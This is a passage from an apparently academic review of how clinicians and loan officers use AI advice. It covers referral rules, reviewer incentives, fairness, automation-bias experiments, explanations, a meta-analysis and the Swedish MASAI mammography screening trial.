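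The benefit depends on the software. Dvijotham and colleagues also simulated a process in which a chest X-ray determines who gets a tuberculosis test, using records from screening centres in Bangladesh where everyone had received both. CoDoC improved the specificity of three commercial products but not the two most accurate ones. For those two, the researchers also tried a much more flexible referral rule, which hardly improved on the software alone even though it had the unfair advantage of learning from the data used to evaluate it. The radiologists may still have noticed things the software missed, but the researchers couldn't tell from the software's score when this happened.

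All these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as purely theoretical in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023). The radiologists had given their opinions in normal practice or for an earlier study, without receiving referrals from CoDoC. Their opinions therefore cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw only difficult images. They might read the images more carefully, or they might recall more women because they expect every image to be suspicious.

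### Effort behind a good model

Referral rules usually treat the person's accuracy as fixed, but people can choose how carefully to check each case. A loan officer who knows that the model is nearly always right has less reason to phone an applicant's employer.

Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), model an organisation that must give either a person or an AI the authority to decide. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the person will make the effort to learn about the options only if she has a reason to. When the organisation needs that effort, it is more likely to give her the authority, and to invest less in the AI's reliability or adopt an AI that may be biased. The result shows that the most accurate software isn't necessarily the best choice for an advisory system. However, few hospitals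 would knowingly buy worse software to keep their radiologists alert, and a better model may well be worth more than the effort it discourages.

A reviewer can also rationally accept advice that is less accurate than her own judgement. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a reviewer who does so if the gain from thinking is too small to justify the effort. Suppose a loan officer would be right 95% of the time and the AI is right 92% of the time. If being right instead of wrong is worth 100 dollars to her personally, checking the file is worth 3 dollars to her on average. If she would pay 5 dollars to avoid the effort, she will accept the AI's output. The lender's 5,400-dollar loss affects her choice only if her employer passes some of it on to her.

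Paying reviewers for accurate results becomes very expensive as models improve. Suppose an officer values the effort of carefully reviewing a file at 5 dollars, and careful review catches half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong in 5% of files, careful review raises the chance of a correct result by 2.5 percentage points, so the bonus for a correct result must be at least 200 dollars. If the model is wrong in 1% of files, the bonus must be at least 1,000 dollars, and the lender would pay it on almost every file. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends earlier work by Bastani and Cachon and proves that, under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the model's errors become rarer.

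Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the cases and paying reviewers to find them. If 2% of files contain a planted error and the officer finds half of these, a bonus of 500 dollars for each one costs the lender an average of 5 dollars per file, which just covers her effort. The lender would have to remove any planted errors she missed before they took effect. The risk of failing to remove one is more serious for patients, so a hospital might prefer to use archived scans.

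However, Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one, so in their model more effort always helps. An officer who earns $500 for finding an error may start to see errors that aren't there. A lender that tried the scheme should also penalise wrong changes to ordinary files when it can detect them.

A better model can make review less useful in two ways. It lowers the break-even spoiling rate, which is the share of correct AI decisions a reviewer can spoil before review adds more errors than it removes. It may also lower the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the reviewer's correction rate falls from 40% to 20%, the break-even spoiling rate drops from 2.1% to 0.2%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also accounts for workers' mistaken beliefs about the AI's abilities,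 which can determine how much effort they make. These calculations leave out professional pride and fear of a lawsuit, either of which may keep a radiologist looking carefully without a bonus.

### Uncertain predictions and unequal treatment

A referral rule can improve average accuracy and still treat some groups worse. Mozannar and Sontag combined a classifier for hateful and offensive tweets with a simulated reviewer. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. The reviewer was designed to be equally accurate on both, and her gap was 3 points. When a standard rule referred cases by comparing the classifier's confidence with the reviewer's, the combined system's gap was 44.9 points, about twice the classifier's own. Mozannar and Sontag's method did not do significantly better. The combined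 system's fairness also depends on which cases reach the reviewer, so adding a fair reviewer does not guarantee it.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of handling uncertain predictions in consumer credit. A lender can withhold an uncertain prediction, so that the loan officer decides without it, or show it with a yellow warning flag. Lenders often have thinner or noisier records for groups that faced discrimination in the past, which makes the model's predictions for these applicants less certain. Either policy would therefore affect them more often than other applicants.

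If the lender withholds uncertain predictions, more applicants go through a slower process that depends on the individual officer. Two equally reliable applicants may be treated differently only because the model had less data on people like one of them. The officer also loses a prediction that, although uncertain, might have helped. Withholding it makes sense only if officers decide these cases better without it, and Sargeant and colleagues argue that they often don't.

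Flagging still shows the officer the prediction, but it may encourage the officer to refuse an applicant whom the model expects to repay. This outcome worries Sargeant and colleagues most, because the officer may be acting on prejudice or a dislike of uncertainty, and the applicant would have been better off without the review. An officer might also approve someone whom the model rates as risky only because she has little credit history. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this would happen often enough to benefit under-represented groups overall.

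Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues consider withholding harder to justify than flagging, because the lender could instead recalibrate the model, set separate thresholds for different groups or use flags. They leave open whether flagging leads to better decisions. Their lender is hypothetical, and they did not test how officers respond to flags.

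Their measure of uncertainty also fits real lending imperfectly. It is highest when the model gives an applicant a 50% chance of default, the point where their hypothetical lender switches from approval to refusal. For a lender with a 10% cut-off, the closest decisions are near 10%, and most of the applicants flagged around 50% would be people it would refuse anyway.

British law gives lenders conflicting incentives about involving an officer. Doing so can take a decision outside the safeguards of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but overrides that fall mainly on one group increase the risk of a discrimination claim. Sargeant and colleagues call for studies of whether flags lead to different override rates for different groups. A lender could start with the flagged applicants whom the model predicted would repay, and compare how often its officers refuse them in each group.

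## Experiments on how clinicians use diagnostic advice

Whether a clinician's review removes more errors than it adds depends on how often the clinician corrects wrong outputs and how often they change right ones to wrong ones. Researchers have measured this mostly in two kinds of experiment. In a *vignette study*, clinicians read or watch a short case and write down a diagnosis or plan. In a *reader study*, they interpret stored images whose correct reading the researchers already know, often once with the software's help and once without.

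Both kinds of experiment let researchers plant wrong advice and count how many clinicians follow it, which would be unethical with real patients. But the participants know that their mistakes will not harm a patient. They may look less carefully than they would at work, or more carefully because someone is watching.

The mix of cases is also unusual. In the screening example above, 60 women in 10,000 had cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) gave radiologists old screening mammograms in which half the women had cancer, to test how such a high rate affects their reading. Radiologists who find cancer in half the women they examine have good reason to suspect it in the next one.

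Most experiments end before clinicians can learn from mistakes. In a hospital, biopsy results come back within weeks, and a radiologist may discover that the software keeps mistaking old scars for tumours. She has no chance to discover this in an afternoon of test cases. But months of correct outputs might also make her more careless than she would be in an experiment. The errors that clinicians make in these experiments could therefore be more or less common in practice.

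### Wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that guides what happens to the patient next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

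| Readers | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, but they still gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the software did, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

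The middle column shows that even when the suggestion was right, readers departed from it in nearly one case in five. If these rates held elsewhere, an inexperienced reader would improve on the software only if it was wrong about half the time, and a very experienced one only if it was wrong more than about 28% of the time. This test is harsh because it counts any departure from the exact category as an error, even though neighbouring categories sometimes lead to the same next step.

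The readers never graded the images without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the experiment strong evidence of the effect but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the product was simulated. A real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would also probably soon lose its users' trust.

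Experience protected readers more fully against wrong AI advice in a smaller study of cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so false alarms may affect very experienced readers more than these results suggest.

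Some researchers also overstate automation bias by the way they count it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts any answer that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. This includes mistakes the residents would have made without the AI. Only a comparison with unaided answers can separate those mistakes from the ones the AI caused.

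In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing an ordinary model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

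One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A doctor who used the model for a year might notice this pattern, but each participant in the study saw only three biased predictions and so had little chance of noticing it.

Language models add a complication because doctors can usually decide whether to consult them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could read or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors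 into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The score covers all six cases, but only three had faulty recommendations, so the loss on those three was presumably about twice as large. Consulting the model was voluntary, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether GPT-4o helped or harmed overall.

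GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, but the trial is less dated than this suggests, because Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians respond to an error rather than how often the model makes one.

Experiments published in 2026 compare each clinician's answers with and without advice, so readers can count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more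 or less than 25% of a tissue sample.

| Experiment | Answers given with AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Lung pathology | 5,264 | 477 | 32 |
| Tumour cell share | 560 | 29 | 38 |

In the first two experiments the advice helped far more often than it hurt, and in the third it did slightly more harm than good. These ratios depend on how often the software was wrong as well as on the people using it, so they do not mean that lung pathologists use advice better. *Stuck on Suggestions* also tested time pressure. The experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7% of readings with or without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate under it.

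The table compares clinicians with their own unaided answers, not with the software, but the published counts for the dermatology questions allow both comparisons. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with CORA's help, while CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of the 736 cases. After seeing its answer, the physicians avoided 31 of its 92 errors but ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases it had got right. The advice clearly helped them, but they did not achieve complementarity, because CORA alone was more accurate than the physicians using it.

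### Good advice that clinicians neglect

Those 67 cases show a harmful but less noticeable fault. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied it on a much larger scale. In the paper's current version, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospital. A radiologist saw some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI model's predictions and some with both. The predictions were probabilities, such as a 30% chance of fluid around the lungs.

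The researchers used three designs to rule out different problems. Some radiologists saw different patients under each experimental condition. Others saw the same patients again after at least two weeks, when they had probably forgotten the cases. The rest read each case twice in a row, first without the predictions and then with them. Together, the radiologists made 41,920 judgements about whether a patient had a particular medical condition.

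The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists performed better when they saw the clinical history, which the AI had not used. They therefore had the kind of independent information that should make a person and a model perform better together than either does alone.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing gain by two mistakes. In simplified form, a radiologist who receives a prediction should update her estimate like this:

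log(new odds) = log(old odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio measures only what the prediction adds to what a radiologist has already seen. If she uses the advice correctly, *b* is 1. The radiologists behaved as if *b* were smaller, underweighting the AI compared with their own reading. They also treated the AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent evidence, an error called correlation neglect.

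An invented example shows how the mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9 on its own, but she gives it half the correct weight, so *b* is 0.5. Her odds triple to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

If the AI's prediction is based on something she missed, the ratio of 9 is right and she should have moved to even odds, or 50%, so her estimate of 25% is much too low. If the prediction is mostly based on the same faint shadow she had already considered, it adds little, perhaps a ratio of 2. The right answer is then 18%, and her estimate is too high. The same habit causes both errors, so telling her to trust the AI more would correct the first and worsen the second.

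Confident AI predictions improved the radiologists' performance, and uncertain ones made it worse. An uncertain prediction often adds little information beyond the radiologist's own doubts about a shadow, but she may take it as a second reason to worry.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. Referral systems such as CoDoC also divide cases between clinicians and AI, which makes some decisions automatic. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, later said in a statement from RSNA (2025), "We're stuck between distrust and dependence." He and the cardiologist Eric Topol also later argued for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists.

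There are reasons for caution about the conclusion. The right answers came from the combined opinions of five radiologists at another hospital, not from confirmed diagnoses, so a participant who saw something the five had missed would have counted as wrong. The AI model dates from 2019. The participating radiologists received no feedback that might have taught them how much to rely on its predictions, although about 60% had used AI tools before.

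The underweighting seems fairly robust. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants held on to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. Theorists have begun to build on these results. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes much the same outcomes as Amin and colleagues' framework, but also accounts for how much a worker trusts the AI.

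A person who gives advice partial weight in every case will sometimes trust it too much, as Dratsch's readers seemed to, and sometimes too little, as Agarwal's seemed to. CORA's users made both mistakes in the same session. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their own answer 35% of the time. The physicians lacked a way to tell these two situations apart, so a general warning about automation bias might reduce the second figure but would probably reduce the first as well.

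### Physicians and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment with a language model, also found that physicians neglected the advice they were given. The researchers randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases either with their usual resources or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

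Part of the gap may come from differences in skill at using the model. The researchers wrote their prompt carefully and entered the whole case, while a physician in a hurry might ask about only one symptom. But better prompts would not help when physicians see a good answer and reject it because it conflicts with their own first idea.

GPT-4 was released in 2023, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. Later trials have been more favourable to the combination of physician and model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh's group, on decisions about treatment and further care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. They did no better than GPT-4 alone.

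In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also covers, the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician's. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again neither was clearly better than the AI alone. Physicians therefore appear to have become better at benefiting from the advice, though the trials have not shown that they improve on it.

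Training and workflow design may explain some of the improvement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that benefits have been stronger where physicians had learned about AI beforehand or followed a collaborative procedure. Its own experiment used simulated consultations instead of written cases. An AI listened and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. This is closer to practice, because whoever writes a case has already done much of the diagnostic work by choosing which facts to include.

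Microsoft's MAI-DxO also has to gather its own facts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts and coordinates their work. It selects questions about the patient's history, processes the answers, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses as results arrive. A preliminary version of the research appeared in 2025, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on October 22, 2026.

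| Who diagnosed the cases | 304 complex published cases | Emergency department cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | |
| Physicians without them | 22% | |
| Physicians | | 47% |

These figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The complex cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult. A hospital would normally bring in specialists for such patients, but the physicians in the comparison worked individually. Their score rose from 22% to 36% when they could look things up, which indicates how much it depends on the conditions the researchers choose. The gap was smaller but still large in the emergency cases, which are more typical.

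No physician in the experiment received MAI-DxO's advice, so the results are not direct evidence about advisory use, but they do suggest that complementarity is harder to achieve. If the system names the right disease in 83 cases out of 100 and the physician in 36, she will often have to accept a diagnosis she could not have reached herself. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, but EconoTimes reports that it will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, which would again leave physicians working with the system untested.

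### Labels, order and forced reflection

Changing how advice is presented, most simply by changing its label, might help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI Say*, gave radiologists and other physicians chest X-rays with written advice, some of it wrong. People had written all the advice, but some was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it had the AI label. Yet wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whichever label it had, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) also reports in its account of the experiment. Radiologists who say they distrust AI may therefore follow its errors as readily as a colleague's.

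The effort of disagreeing may matter more than the label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. They were not diagnosing patients, but the finding supports the worry about screens where agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written reason.

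Another option is to make clinicians record their own opinion before they see the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded an opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They also found its advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an opinion first did not make the task take longer.

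Radiologists who committed to a judgment before seeing the advice became more attached to their own view, which made them less likely to follow bad advice but also less likely to follow good advice. Committing first would therefore help a hospital with weak software and hurt one with excellent software. Everett and colleagues' later trial suggests that the order may matter less with a strong language model, since physicians improved whether its opinion came before or after their own.

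Recording the first opinion also lets a hospital measure what the advice changes. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used this sequence with 50 physicians, who watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan, and then consulted an AI. Comparing the two answers shows how the physicians changed their plans, but not whether they would have planned better if they had seen the advice at the start.

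Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested stronger ways of making people reflect. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. All three methods are forms of *cognitive forcing*, design features that interrupt quick agreement.

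Participants who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received suggestions with a simple explanation. But they disliked the designs that worked best. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do less for the careless reviewers they are meant to help. Results from a meal quiz may not apply in a hospital, where a doctor may see 30 patients a day and has stronger reasons both to think and to save time. A doctor who dislikes the delay may get around it, for example by typing a random diagnosis to see the AI's answer sooner.

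### Explanations and confidence signals

Regulators have favoured explanations over other remedies. In the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation partly because a doctor can review the basis of its advice. Experiments so far provide only modest evidence that explanations work.

Half of the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw heatmaps, coloured areas on the X-ray that mark what most influenced the model. With the ordinary model, clinicians' accuracy rose above the baseline by 4.4 percentage points with heatmaps and 2.9 points without them. With the biased models, it fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without them. Heatmaps may have reduced this loss by about 2 points, but the uncertainty range runs from a slight harm to a gain of about 7 points.

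The failure occurred even though the heatmaps contained the clue. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs. A clinician had to notice this, know that bone density is a poor indicator of pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Clinicians may have instead taken a coloured patch on an X-ray as evidence of careful analysis.

In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added to the prediction. The small gain from the heatmap could be due to chance, and practice may explain part of the first gain, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, treats this experiment as some of the better evidence on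 the subject. Only eight of the studies in the review, about 16%, had a low risk of bias, and one of these tested people without medical expertise.

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which doctors should find easier to assess than a heatmap, but studies of these explanations have had mixed results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered three times: alone, after seeing a model's answer, and after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was misleading, they often failed to improve or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not correct this. The estimates are very imprecise but show no sign of a benefit.

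*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reported a more encouraging result. It randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases with no advice, a plain answer, a list of alternative diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning diagnosed most accurately. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps people accept a right answer more than it helps them reject a wrong one.

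In the experiment with CORA, Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer, separately from whether the answer was correct.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: share who switched to its answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: share who kept their answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

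Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA was right much more often when its citations supported it. On the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, its answers were correct 93% of the time with a supportive citation and 66% of the time without one. But when a wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Perhaps the physicians were already unsure about the questions on which CORA gave wrong answers with supportive citations. Even so, the result is a warning for regulators who treat visible sources as a safeguard, because the misled physicians had looked at the sources.

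A confidence signal takes less effort to use than an explanation, because it indicates when the doctor should be careful but not why. After their mammogram experiment, Dratsch's group suggested showing readers how confident the software was in each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested a version of this idea with a newer language model, ChatGPT-5.1. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult the model's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and saw a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation.

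These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The combination of cues is one of the few remedies that have improved clinicians' performance in a randomised trial, but nobody can tell which cue helped because the physicians received both.

The traffic light showed the average judgement of three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence. Such a light works only when the other models do not share ChatGPT's mistake. Errors that researchers insert on purpose may be unusually easy for other models to detect, whereas a mistake of ChatGPT's own could come from a gap in the medical literature that misleads all four. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would be a more demanding test, and would also show how often a red light makes physicians reject correct advice.

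### The meta-analysis and later reviews

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations to combine experiments with different scoring systems.

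On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A company that sells diagnostic software can truthfully quote the first finding without mentioning the second. Both findings agree with the trials of physicians described above.

Results varied widely around this average, so Vaccaro and colleagues looked for *moderators*, features of an experiment that predict its result. The most important was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, they and the AI together outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about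 it.

People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to decide between options, as in diagnosis, but not when it was to create something, such as a text. This contrast is less certain because only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which fits the heatmap results better than the later traffic-light result.

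The comparison may be unfair to the combination because, in a small experiment, the better of the two individual scores is partly due to luck and so tends to be inflated. This could explain some of the average loss, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation where the AI was stronger. A more serious limitation is that most of the experiments had a person decide every case with AI advice. Few divided the cases, for example by letting the AI decide those on which it was more accurate, so the average is little evidence of how well referral works.

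The experiments also predate the models that doctors use now. If the moderator still holds, adding a person will lower accuracy on more diagnostic tasks as models get stronger. But doctors might make better use of a chatbot that can answer their questions than of the fixed predictions in most of the older experiments. Finding out whether adding a doctor still lowers accuracy requires comparing doctors who use the newer models with those models alone.

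A later synthesis by Wang and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, focuses on clinicians who use language models. On average, these clinicians did better on several measures of diagnosis than clinicians without the models. The size of the benefit varied between models, study designs and types of case, and there was a substantial risk that weak methods and unpublished negative results had inflated it. Because the comparison is with unaided clinicians, it corresponds to the more favourable of Vaccaro and colleagues' two averages.

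## Trials of diagnostic advice in working clinics

A randomised trial in a working clinic can test whether patients do better when the clinic adopts diagnostic software. Experiments with stored images and written cases show only how clinicians react to its advice. In a trial, researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to get the software, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and then follow what happens to the patients. Disease occurs at its usual rate, and clinicians face their normal queues and have months to learn where the software errs.

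In a trial, unlike in a reader study, researchers cannot plant wrong advice and rarely know what a clinician would have decided without the software. They compare group averages, so they seldom see which decisions the advice improved or made worse.

### The MASAI mammography trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After each X-ray, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10.

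One radiologist read each image that scored 1 to 9, and two read each image that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the image before switching the marks on. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists made every recall decision and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

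The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from the trial's latest report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). *Interval cancers* are cancers found between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

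| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (women recalled without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. The trial was mainly designed to check that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and the results ruled out an increase that large. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

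The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance. The rest would presumably have appeared at a later screening round, or never. Finding a tumour two years earlier can save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her leads to needless treatment. Sensitivity rises in both cases because the researchers calculate it as the share of all known cancers that screening found.

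The types of tumour are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ tumours, the kind most likely to stay harmless. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that this pattern suggests a benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but only later screening rounds can confirm it.

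The results may not apply to every programme. Radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the images. Most of these radiologists were experienced, and they recalled few women by international standards. The second reader could also see the first reader's assessment, so standard double reading there was less independent than in programmes where the two read separately.

### How much of the gain came from advice

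MASAI combined an advisory system with an automatic decision. The software decided whether a second radiologist would read each woman's mammogram, but a radiologist decided whether to recall her. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the first 80,000 women that show why the software could make its decision fairly safely.

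| Score | Women in the AI group | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Almost all the reduction in work came from this automatic triage. In the full trial, about 49,000 women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which accounts for the 48,000 fewer readings.

Triage is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, though. Women with a score of 10 had two readers in both groups, and everyone else in the AI group had fewer readers than usual. Removing a reader normally means finding fewer cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The gain therefore probably came from showing radiologists the score and the marks, and from the instruction about the top 1%. Shorter queues may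 also have left them more alert.

Hernström and colleagues meant the score to influence the radiologists, and call this a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that one woman in 14 has cancer should be more suspicious of a faint shadow than one who knows that the figure is one in 5,000. But she may wrongly count the same shadow twice, once in the score and once in her own reading of the image, as Agarwal's radiologists seemed to. If the Malmö radiologists did this, it did not noticeably increase false alarms.

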